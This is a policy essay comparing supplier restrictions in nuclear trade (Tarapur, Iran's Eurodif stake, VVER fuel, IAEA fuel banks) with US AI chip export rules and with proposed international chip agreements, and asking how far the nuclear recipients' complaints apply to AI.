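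India had Tarapur in mind when it negotiated its 2008 agreement with the US. The US agreed to support a fuel reserve that would last the lifetime of India's reactors, and promised to bring together other friendly suppliers if deliveries stopped. President Bush told Congress that these commitments were political and not legally binding. That may matter less than it seems, because fuel deliveries to Tarapur stopped despite the binding guarantee of 1963.

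### Iran's share in a French enrichment plant

Iran tried to secure its fuel by becoming an owner of an enrichment plant. France was short of money after oil prices quadrupled, and *Oil for Atoms* (Auffant, 2022) describes how the Shah offered France oil in exchange for reactors. As part of the partnership, Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the Eurodif enrichment plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the plant's output, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

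Iran held its shares in Eurodif through a joint company, Sofidif. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, so its indirect stake in the plant was 10%. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a report that Iran also owned 20% of Coredif, a consortium set up to consider a second plant.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new rulers abandoned nuclear power, cancelled the Eurodif agreement and stopped paying. They also cancelled two French reactors at Darkhovin, near the Iraqi border. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*, the French kept the components and used them in two reactors at Gravelines in northern France. French companies sought compensation through arbitration and the courts. In *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif*, the parties disputed whether the companies could freeze the money France owed Iran on the loan.

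The two governments settled at the end of 1991. Iran recovered $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and the French companies received compensation, partly from an export insurer. If all the money had come at the end, Iran would have earned about 3% a year over some 17 years, well below inflation. Its actual return was slightly higher because France had paid some instalments in the 1980s.

By 1991 Iran wanted nuclear power again and asked for enriched uranium under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept its shares, but under the 1991 settlement it had "no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium" (French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2007). In 2007 France also blocked Iran's dividends to comply with UN sanctions.

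Iran cites this history as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that it must enrich uranium itself. But Iran broke the contract first, and its secret work on centrifuges began in the mid-1980s, several years before France refused to deliver. Iran is right, though, that its shares did not help it get uranium from a plant on French soil once the two governments had fallen out.

### Fuel made for one kind of reactor

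A buyer can also depend on one company for reasons that have little to do with export rules. A utility can buy enriched uranium from any enricher, but the finished fuel has to fit its reactor. Russian-designed VVER reactors take hexagonal assemblies, while most Western reactors take square ones. A new manufacturer's fuel has to match the original in size, strength, water flow and nuclear behaviour. The manufacturer then needs the national regulator's approval, which usually involves testing a few assemblies in a reactor through several refuelling cycles of a year or more each. Long contracts for parts and maintenance increase this dependence.

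European experience shows that reactor buyers can change fuel supplier, although the first attempts took a long time. Aris (2026), in *Rosatom is building 28 reactors abroad and negotiating 50 more*, is therefore wrong to call a reactor a 60-year fuel contract "with a supplier the buyer cannot change". The Czech utility ČEZ started its Temelín reactors with Westinghouse fuel in 2000, but the assemblies bent and leaked, and about ten years later ČEZ went back to the Russian supplier. In Ukraine, Westinghouse had to redesign its fuel after assemblies were damaged, and later customers benefited from that work.

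| Reactors | Project or contract began | Regular use of Westinghouse fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger VVERs in Ukraine | 2000 | About 2015, after a redesign | About 15 years |
| Smaller VVERs at Rivne, Ukraine | 2020 | 2023 | 3 years |
| Loviisa, Finland | 2022 | 2024 | 2 years |
| Kozloduy 5, Bulgaria | 2022 | 2024 | Under 2 years |

The short times in the lower rows are possible only because Westinghouse had already designed and tested fuel for both sizes of reactor. Framatome has been slower. While it develops its own design, its quickest option has been to make the Russian one under licence, which would move production to the EU but still depend on Russian know-how. According to CSIS, even Hungary has signed fuel contracts with both companies, although its government stayed on good terms with Moscow after 2022 and won a sanctions exemption for its new Russian reactors.

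Russian deliveries of enriched uranium are a poor measure of this kind of dependence. The EU imported €163.5 million worth in the first four months of 2026, almost eight times as much as a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026). April accounted for 55% of the total and France for 86% of April's imports, so nearly half of the total went to France in a single month. France has no Russian-designed reactors. Russian state media presented the figures as proof that Europe could not do without Russia, but analysts attributed the jump to the timing of a few large shipments.

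The annual figures show a slower change. Deliveries from plants in the EU rose by a third in 2025, much faster than Russian deliveries, raising the EU plants' share from 64% to 72.9%. Utilities also bought more than they loaded into their reactors, so they were evidently building up stocks, some of which were Russian.

This dependence on fuel design arose for commercial reasons, not from the NSG's restraint on enrichment. A country may make its own fuel assemblies, and suppliers guard that technology less closely than centrifuges. Westinghouse invested in fuel for European VVERs because there were dozens of them, and the American government helped pay for the early work in Ukraine. Western companies have had less reason to design fuel for the newer VVER-1200, the model Rosatom is building in Bangladesh and Turkey.

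### Rosatom's loans and its competitors

Russian loans also tie buyers to Russia and can expose them to its disputes with other countries. Bangladesh's loan for the Rooppur plant is about $11.4 billion. After 2022, Western sanctions on Russian banks made it hard for Bangladesh to pay even the interest. CSIS reports that Russia first refused payment in Chinese currency, then agreed in April 2023 to accept $300 million that way, but was still looking for other payment methods afterwards. Bangladesh also had to turn away a Russian ship carrying equipment for the plant.

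Turkey had similar trouble at Akkuyu. An American bank froze $2 billion meant for construction. Germany delayed an export permit for electrical equipment from Siemens Energy, so Rosatom bought replacements in China. Turkey persuaded Washington to exempt the project in 2025, and that December it announced another $9 billion of Russian financing. But having one Russian plant has not committed Turkey to buying more. It is reportedly considering South Korea for its second nuclear site and China for its third.

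Kazakhstan has gone further by dividing its orders between Rosatom and CNNC. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said he expected technology transfer, training and local manufacturing from the Chinese project. Kazakhstan can ask for these because it mines a large share of the world's uranium and borders both Russia and China. Uzbekistan has also been cautious, and postponed pouring concrete for small Russian reactors while it examined the design and the finances, because Rosatom had made clear it would not pay for them.

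Buyers with money, uranium or a useful location can limit their dependence by dealing with several sellers. Bangladesh had fewer choices. It could not have paid for the Rooppur nuclear plant itself, and no Western company would have lent it 90% of the cost, as Russia did. The loan made Bangladesh dependent on Russia, but Bangladesh also got a plant that it would probably not have had otherwise.

### The company Iran proposed to Britain

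Some buyers wanted a share of the industry more than they wanted finance. In January 1976 Britain's energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Etemad, Iran's nuclear chief, that self-sufficiency was unrealistic because Western countries all depended on each other in nuclear matters. Etemad answered that it was quite a different matter "for a Middle Eastern oil producer to be dependent on the West".

*The Curious Case of the Nuclear Company of Britain and Iran* (Ansari, 2017) reconstructs what followed, largely from British government files. In February 1977 Walter Marshall, chief scientist at the Department of Energy, visited Tehran expecting a routine meeting, but Etemad proposed that Iran invest in Britain's declining nuclear industry so that it could build pressurised water reactors for both countries. Marshall returned with a team in July, and after three days of hard bargaining the two sides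 had a plan for an equally owned company that would be the only supplier of such reactors in Britain. Work would start in Britain and move to Iran in stages, and both partners would have "full and equal access to technology".

This was much more than any supplier had offered Iran before. French and German companies were selling it complete plants, and Etemad complained that the Germans would not share their technology or use Iranian components. Britain had more to gain from sharing. Lord Aldington, who chaired the country's National Nuclear Corporation, expected orders worth £100–180 million a year from 1985 and work for tens of thousands of people.

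Enrichment was the difficult part. Etemad said he was not seeking an enrichment plant soon, but he would not sign anything that forbade one. Marshall told him that Britain would want a 20% limit on enrichment, control over re-exports, and an agreement that would stay in force if Iran left the NPT. In private, Marshall thought Britain could "put him off until near the end of the century". The note recording this would have been good evidence for any recipient who suspected that suppliers promised technology to delay handing it over.

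Export rules would have complicated the partnership later, but the plan failed for other reasons. Iranian-made parts for the German reactors at Bushehr had not been good enough, and the Shah wanted his power stations on time, so by late 1977 Iran had gone back to ordering complete plants from abroad. Then Britain decided not to build pressurised water reactors, and in March 1978 Marshall agreed with Etemad that the opportunity had passed.

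### Technical assistance and fuel banks

Supplier governments answer complaints about Article IV by pointing to what they give through the IAEA. Its technical cooperation programme trains specialists and buys equipment, mostly for uses such as medicine, farming and water. According to Maletta and colleagues, the programme gained a fund for extra voluntary contributions in 2010 and a forum on peaceful uses in 2022. Recipients value the programme and regularly ask for more money for it. But it spends roughly €100 million a year across some 150 countries and territories, less than 1% of the Rooppur loan, and it does not supply power reactors or their fuel.

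Guaranteed fuel supplies come closer to what India and Iran lacked. The IAEA owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, held in reserve at a metals plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. An American foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, offered the first $50 million in 2006 with money from the investor Warren Buffett, and governments added about $100 million. The uranium arrived in 2019.

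A country can apply to this fuel bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot buy fuel any other way. It must have full-scope safeguards in force. The IAEA's latest report must have found no diversion of the country's declared material, and the agency's board must not be examining the country's safeguards record. If the IAEA's director general agrees, the country pays the market price in advance, and the agency uses the money to refill the bank. The bank holds uranium hexafluoride, so the country still needs a company to turn it into fuel that fits its reactor.

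No country is known to have used the bank, perhaps only because the market has worked. The bank may also make suppliers less tempted to cut off customers, who could turn to it instead. But the reserve is small, about enough to fill one large reactor once. It also would not have helped India or Iran, the two countries with the best-known grievances, because India has never accepted full-scope safeguards and the IAEA's board has been examining Iran's record for most of the time since 2003.

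Russia offers two further guarantees at Angarsk in Siberia. It keeps a reserve of 120 tonnes, which the IAEA can release to a country whose supplier has cut it off for political reasons. It also opened an international enrichment centre there in 2007, in which other countries can buy shares and receive enrichment services without access to the technology. Their position closely resembles Iran's in Eurodif. Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine each took 10%, though Ukraine's share is presumably of little use to it now that Russia has invaded.

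Several developing countries distrusted these schemes because the first proposals gave them reason to think they would have to give up their right to enrich in order to qualify. In his 2004 speech on enrichment, President Bush offered reliable fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Two years later, six enriching countries suggested guarantees for buyers that had chosen not to enrich, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative described its bank as meant for countries that relied on foreign fuel.

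The votes on the IAEA's board reflect this suspicion. In 2009 eight developing countries, including Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and South Africa, voted against the Russian reserve, but the board approved it. A year later, no country voted against the IAEA's own bank, though six abstained. The bank's rules do not require users to renounce enrichment, and they state that countries keep their rights to develop a fuel cycle. The objectors had won their main point in writing, but they could still worry that governments would use the bank to argue that countries without an enrichment plant did not need one.

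### What Brazil and Japan gained by enriching

Brazil first tried to buy enrichment technology from West Germany as part of a 1975 reactor deal, but the process never became commercial. From 1979, the Brazilian navy secretly developed its own centrifuges, partly to fuel a submarine. The civil enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, opened in 2006 and completed its first phase in 2022.

That phase can meet 70% of the needs of Angra 1, the smaller of Brazil's two reactors. If fuel needs are proportional to size, this is a little over a fifth of what the two reactors use together. Brazil still buys most of its enrichment abroad. It also has no commercial conversion plant, so it depends on foreign companies to turn its uranium into gas for enrichment. After more than forty years, Brazil has a technology that no supplier can withdraw, but a long interruption of imports would still stop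 most of its nuclear power.

Japan had more reactors and more money, and it also had reason to worry about suppliers. In 1977 Canada suspended uranium exports to Japan and the European Community until they accepted stricter terms. Japan's centrifuge plant at Rokkasho opened in 1992 and grew to about 1.05 million SWU a year. It cost roughly ¥250 billion to build, or about $2 billion at the time. That is about $1,900 per SWU of annual capacity, or $1,300 if the sum covers the full 1.5 million SWU that Japan planned. Urenco has spent about $1,160 per SWU in New Mexico, in later dollars, which were worth less. Rokkasho's first centrifuges broke down one after another, and by the end of 2010 none was running.

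Japan has been replacing them slowly, and its utilities have bought most of their enrichment from abroad throughout. So neither country freed itself from foreign suppliers, and both probably paid more than Urenco would have charged. In return, they gained a working technology, a stronger negotiating position and the means to expand if imports ever stopped for good.

A stockpile is cheaper than an enrichment plant as protection against a shorter interruption. Two years of enrichment for one large reactor would cost about $30 million at the average American price in 2025, and the uranium would cost more than that. A plant to serve that reactor would cost $163 million even on the lower estimate, not counting the cost of developing a centrifuge. India asked for such a reserve in 2008, after its experience at Tarapur, and European utilities have been building up theirs since the war in Ukraine.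 A stockpile would not satisfy a government that wants to sell enrichment or keep open the option of a weapon, and the suppliers' restraint burdens those buyers most.

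## Rules that sort countries into AI tiers and the firms they favour

Companies train and run large AI models in data centres filled with specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. A company or government without enough chips of its own can rent them from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The US has required licences to export the best AI chips to China since October 2022. It has since extended its controls to many friendly countries, and it treats companies there differently depending on where they are headquartered.

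### The Diffusion Rule's three groups of countries

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. Chinese companies had been buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and renting others in foreign data centres, so BIS required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. It relaxed this requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes this system in detail.

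The top group included the US and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the UK and ten members of the European Union. These countries kept almost unrestricted access to chips. The bottom group included China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and about twenty other places, most of them under American arms embargoes. BIS would normally refuse licences for this group. All other countries were in the middle group. A company had the status of the country where its ultimate parent was based, so a Chinese firm's French subsidiary counted as Chinese.

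The middle group was a strange mixture. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, points out that it put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen. It also included Poland and the three Baltic states, which are among the strongest supporters of American security policy in Europe. Harithas infers that Washington wanted allies whose export controls also closely matched its own. Gibson Dunn gives much the same explanation.

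BIS capped each middle-group country's chip imports for 2025 to 2027 at 790 million total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The cap was equal to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for AI, and that many would have cost about $1.25 billion. BIS would presume approval for orders up to the cap and refusal beyond it. India had the same allowance as a country with a thousandth of its population. A government could have its cap doubled by aligning its export controls with American ones, but the rule offered no way to move up to the top group.

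A single buyer could also import up to 1,699 H100s a year without a licence, which was enough for a university or a small company. These chips did not count towards the cap.

Harithas calculated that the same cap of 790 million TPP would allow 21,987 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 13,192 of its GB300s. A country would get the same computing power from fewer chips, but with a fixed allowance it would fall further behind the largest American companies, which were adding computing power every year.

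BIS also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run a copy of it. The control covered unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, more than developers had used for GPT-4. Companies from the top group could store such weights in a secure data centre in a middle-group country, but BIS would normally refuse to let anyone there receive them. BIS also claimed authority over models trained abroad on controlled chips. A Brazilian company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send its own weights to another country, unless it published them.

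The Biden administration gave security and economic reasons for the tiers. The White House (2025) warned that hostile governments could use AI for cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, inferred that one aim was to make other countries dependent on American equipment before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

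### Buying chips or renting them from an American company

The Diffusion Rule let data-centre operators apply for two kinds of advance approval. "Universal" approval, open only to companies from the top group, let a company install chips in any middle-group country under a single authorisation, without using up that country's cap. The company could keep no more than 7% of its total computing power in any one of these countries and no more than 25% outside the top group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the US. "National" approval was for companies from the middle group, which needed a separate authorisation for each country and had to stay under a ceiling that rose every quarter.

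Suppose an American cloud company owned the equivalent of a million H100s. With universal approval, it could install 7% of them, or 70,000, in one middle-group country. Local buyers there could together import only 49,901 under ordinary licences. The country could get 40% more computing power by letting the American company build there than by buying its own chips, and it could do both. Any company with more than about 713,000 H100s could exceed the country's own cap.

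| Route | Most computing power in one country, in H100s |
|---|---|
| All local buyers, under ordinary licences | 49,901 through 2027 |
| The same, if BIS doubled the cap | 99,802 through 2027 |
| One American cloud company that owned a million | 70,000 |
| Three such companies | 210,000 |
| One local company with national approval | About 100,000 by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027 |

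In the last row, however, a local company with national approval could eventually have installed far more than the American company in the example, which would have had to own nearly 4.6 million H100s to match it. The rule favoured American companies more clearly in how hard the approval was to get.

Applicants of both kinds had to satisfy four government departments and meet long lists of security requirements, but the big cloud companies already had most of the systems this required. According to Harithas, BIS "strongly encouraged" middle-group applicants to obtain a government-to-government assurance first. These applicants also had to show that they were reducing their reliance on Chinese suppliers, which would have been expensive because many had installed Chinese networking equipment for its low price.

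Renting also gave a country less control than owning. The American company could choose which local customers to serve, it could not rent to Chinese customers, and the US government could withdraw its approval.

The limits on American companies were looser than they appear. More than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the US, and more than three-quarters was in the top group of countries, according to industry figures cited by Harithas. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that American companies could still make large investments in most of the world without applying for a licence each time.

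### How companies and governments reacted

Most of the companies that BIS apparently favoured did not want the rule. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it "misguided" and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness. Nvidia sells chips to buyers everywhere, so it stood to lose orders from any country that reached its cap. Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, warned that the rule would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors.

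Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration in February 2025 to drop the caps on the middle group but keep the security standards. Microsoft was an obvious candidate for universal approval, so its objection is some evidence that it did not expect to gain overall. Anthropic, which develops AI models and buys computing power, supported the controls and wanted to lower the limit on orders that needed no licence.

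Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the rule split the EU by leaving 17 of its 27 members outside the top group. They argued that European purchases of AI chips were an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk.

Critics also compared the country caps with what single companies owned. The Diplomat (2025) noted that Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 advanced chips in a new data centre, about twice the cap for a middle-group country. Some defenders replied that few of these countries had ever been serious contenders in AI. Harithas answered that telling countries they are unlikely to succeed is very different from telling them "you are not allowed to try". He expected some of them to work together on a modest AI industry that did not depend on Washington, or to turn to models with published weights, many of them Chinese.

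The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, just before exporters had to start complying, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The formal repeal came eighteen months later.

### Deals with the Gulf states and packages for export

The Trump administration had signalled that it wanted a simpler framework, according to another Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025). In the meantime, the administration negotiated with individual governments. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the US and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build it and run it with American partners. Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed company, Humain, which announced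 large orders from Nvidia.

That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. By Harithas's conversion, each company's limit is more than two and a half times what all ordinary buyers in either country could have imported under the Diffusion Rule. It is much less than the 84,400 GB300s that one company with national approval could have had by the end of 2027.

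These approvals went against the advice of CNAS (2025), a think tank. In April it had recommended that the government keep chip caps on the UAE and Saudi Arabia especially, because they had the means to overtake the US, while making it easy for other countries to buy small quantities. The administration instead made agreements with both countries. Nvidia gained large customers and American cloud companies gained places to build, but only governments with a great deal of money and energy could offer a comparable bargain.

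For other countries, the administration set up the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. It promotes complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. According to the call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026), the Commerce Department accepted bids between 1 April and 30 June 2026 and intended to decide on each within 60 days of judging it complete. These packages suit companies like Nvidia, the large cloud providers and American model developers, and encourage customers to buy together products they might otherwise have bought from different countries.

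American officials promoted the policy at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, announced a National Champions Initiative, a volunteer body called the U.S. Tech Corps, and new financing, including a World Bank fund. These measures were meant to help most countries buy more American technology, after the Diffusion Rule had limited how much they could buy.

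### The chip rule of November 2026

BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a new rule that also introduced restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule removes the caps, the special licence requirement for model weights and most of the related exceptions. It restores the older licence requirements for countries in three of BIS's risk groups, which include China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It also adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS believes traders divert chips from them to China.

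The US has therefore given up the formal three-tier system but still sorts countries. Exports to Poland and Switzerland, which had caps under the Diffusion Rule, do not need a licence based on location alone, while exports to Malaysia and Brazil do.

The five-country requirement exempts chips whose final user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US. The exporter needs no licence for them under this part of the rule and only has to report the shipment. Google could therefore fill a data centre in the southern Malaysian state of Johor with Nvidia's best chips without a licence, while a Malaysian company, or a Japanese or French cloud company, would have to wait for Washington to decide whether to grant one. The exception favours a narrower group of companies than the Diffusion Rule did, which made universal approval available to companies from all the top-group countries.

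In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter recommending Nvidia's shares, Gayed (2026) welcomed the exception as a clear advantage for American companies over foreign competitors. His enthusiasm reflects his interest in promoting the stock, but he describes the exception accurately. He also reports that the first monthly reports under it were due on 1 December.

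A second part of the rule applies everywhere, including to American companies. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is only about 760 H100s. BIS adds up the computing power across data centres that operate as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. Those already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

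This part burdens Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad and the providers that serve them. American cloud companies may also lose Chinese customers, but they have many others. The loss could be much more serious for a local company that built its business around Chinese demand.

BIS (2026) said the purpose was to prevent Chinese companies from evading existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries, and repeated the government's commitment to spreading American technology around the world. The concern about evasion was real, and BIS had already confirmed in May 2026 that sales to companies with Chinese parents need licences wherever the buyer is, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), though officials disagreed about whether the earlier rules had left a gap. A Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips*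 (2026) added the political explanation that the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling, and that Trump was about to meet President Xi Jinping.

Preventing diversion to China is a plausible reason for requiring licences in the five countries, and a company subject to American law may be easier to police. The exception still gives American companies an advantage over local and allied competitors that might be just as careful.

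### Malaysia and Singapore respond

Malaysia has the most at stake. It had attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data-centre and cloud investment came to 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported that projects counting on demand from Chinese AI companies might now be at risk. On 17 November, the day after the US released the rule, shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% during trading, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A fall within one day reflects investors' alarm and is weak evidence of how much business the company will lose.

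The government's first response came from Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani, who said on 18 November that operators should comply with the American restrictions. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer line in parliament on 1 December, after raising his concerns with Trump at a summit of Southeast Asian leaders in Manila. He accepted American conditions for American companies but refused to extend them to investors from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its electronics industry.

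Anwar described the American condition as a ban on exporting chips that American companies make in Malaysia to any country except the US. The November rule is very different, since it covers advanced AI chips entering or moving within Malaysia, so he may have been referring to a separate part of the trade negotiations. His statement still shows that Malaysia hopes to manage the pressure by accepting American terms where American investment is involved while staying open to Chinese companies.

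Singapore mainly defended its reputation. In a statement quoted in Ang (2026), *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, the government said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. It was also discussing the details of the rule with American officials.

Neither country can be sure the terms will last. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted to add further export controls to the annual defence bill.

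### Access to models and complaints about exclusion

The repeal ended the special US licence requirement for the weights of the strongest models, but companies set limits of their own. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. OpenAI had blocked access from China the year before. These policies turn away paying customers, so they are hard to explain as a way of increasing sales, though they may keep competitors from learning from the models.

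China has made the broadest public complaint. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. In 2024, China had sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, which the assembly adopted without a vote. The resolution called for a non-discriminatory business environment, much like the language in China's resolutions on peaceful uses of technology. China is the main target of the chip controls, and its companies would benefit if developing countries looked for other suppliers.

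### Proposals for a nonproliferation treaty for chips

American export rules can change with each administration, and several researchers want more durable rules modelled on nuclear agreements. In one of the most detailed proposals, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calls for an International AI Agency that would set safety and security standards for training the most powerful models and check that governments enforce them. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would then make access to the best chips depend on the agency's findings.

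Under this agreement, a country whose regulation met the agency's standards could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. Participating governments would stop their companies from selling such quantities to any other country. An excluded country could still buy ordinary chips and small amounts of AI computing power, and could qualify later by changing its rules. Belfield stresses that fewer than one in 400,000 chips would be restricted. The agency would also promote research, access to AI and the sharing of its benefits.

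The agreement would develop in four phases.

1. Governments would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its sales and transfers in a registry.
2. Each owner would become responsible for the chips it held, and auditors would make random checks.
3. Manufacturers would build controls into the chips themselves.
4. Participants would withhold chips from countries that stayed outside the agency.

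The third phase would give suppliers unusual power over goods they had already sold. One possible control would slow or stop a chip unless it regularly received digitally signed permission. Another would block a large training run until several parties approved it. Belfield intends these features to discourage smuggling, but legitimate buyers would also depend on continued approval from abroad.

The registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. All but TSMC are American. They would be the main permitted suppliers and buyers because they already dominate the market. Belfield does not propose to reserve it for them, but new sellers would have to join the same tracking system. He thinks only the governments of the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take an active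 part.

Belfield expects other governments to join partly because they would not want an unregulated "compute haven" to endanger them or undercut their companies. They would also want to keep buying chips. A country that stayed out could not rely on a stockpile for long, because new generations of chips quickly make older ones uncompetitive.

Belfield also proposes that the US and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint public-private project, so a country that qualified to import chips might still have no part in developing those models. China would probably be outside the agency at first, but he argues that his agreement would give it a way to regain access, unlike the export controls he was writing about.

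He concedes that critics could object to an "unfair divide" between countries, as they do with the NPT. He mentions the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent losing access. He mainly responds that the US already restricts chips worldwide and is unlikely to stop, so critics should compare his proposal with those controls rather than with an open market.

The proposal also assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. A week after BIS announced the Diffusion Rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to one of OpenAI's best at a small fraction of the price to users. Goujon and colleagues think such savings make large data centres more valuable, because developers with more chips can use the same methods to build bigger models. If they are wrong, withholding chips would protect less than Belfield hopes.

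Other proposals use similar incentives. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Under the proposal, participating governments would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to non-participating countries.

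Hatz observes that a club of technologically advanced states risks creating or deepening a global hierarchy. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work she reviews, raise this objection themselves. They revisit a more radical idea from the 1940s, placing dangerous technology under international control, but admit that governments would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty.

The Soviet Union rejected the best-known version of that idea, the Baruch Plan of 1946, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to see any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead in the same way. In their account, the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that governments can agree on a comparable AI treaty until the major powers see a shared interest in restraint.

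## Which parts of the nuclear complaint apply to AI

Researchers disagree about how much nuclear history applies to AI. Hatz sorted the 43 works in her review by the problem they address: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison argue that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Inspectors can measure uranium more easily than they can examine software. Private companies lead AI research, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research. AI also develops faster than institutions usually respond, and no shock like Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger.

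Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful, because it offers more than an institution to copy. Some authors borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction to argue that countries might hold back from racing to superintelligence if rivals could attack their data centres. Others treat failures such as the Baruch Plan as warnings, or cite old plans for international control to show that governments once took such bold ideas seriously. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. Hatz's judgement is fair, though two of the works she reviews point out that nuclear history happened only once and cannot be rerun. None of her four groups is about trade, and the review mentions the charge of hierarchy only briefly.

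The recipients' complaint suits this kind of comparison, because its five claims held to different degrees in nuclear trade and for different reasons.

### Unequal rights

The first claim was true of nuclear trade because the NPT's text divided countries into two classes and used a cutoff date to fix membership of the upper one. AI has no such treaty. The Diffusion Rule came closest, and the US has repealed it. Belfield's proposed chip agreement has no permanent classes either, since any country could qualify by regulating its AI companies well enough. On paper, that is closer to the NSG's 2011 criteria for buying enrichment technology than to the NPT.

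Those who expect AI to repeat the nuclear pattern can point to who would write the criteria. Belfield expects American allies to start his agency, so a country that failed to meet the criteria would have had no part in writing them, much like Iran in 1975. It would also have a weaker legal position than Iran had, because no AI treaty contains a promise like Article IV's "fullest possible exchange," which the Non-Aligned countries can cite against the nuclear suppliers.

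In one respect, though, an AI agency could be fairer than the NPT, which exempts the five nuclear-weapon states from full inspections. An AI agency would mainly inspect the companies that train the largest models. Belfield estimates that these would be five to ten of the world's biggest companies, nearly all in the leading countries. The burden would then fall mainly on companies in the leading countries, unless their governments refused inspections. They might refuse, since the US once rejected a plan for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it could expose companies' secrets (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

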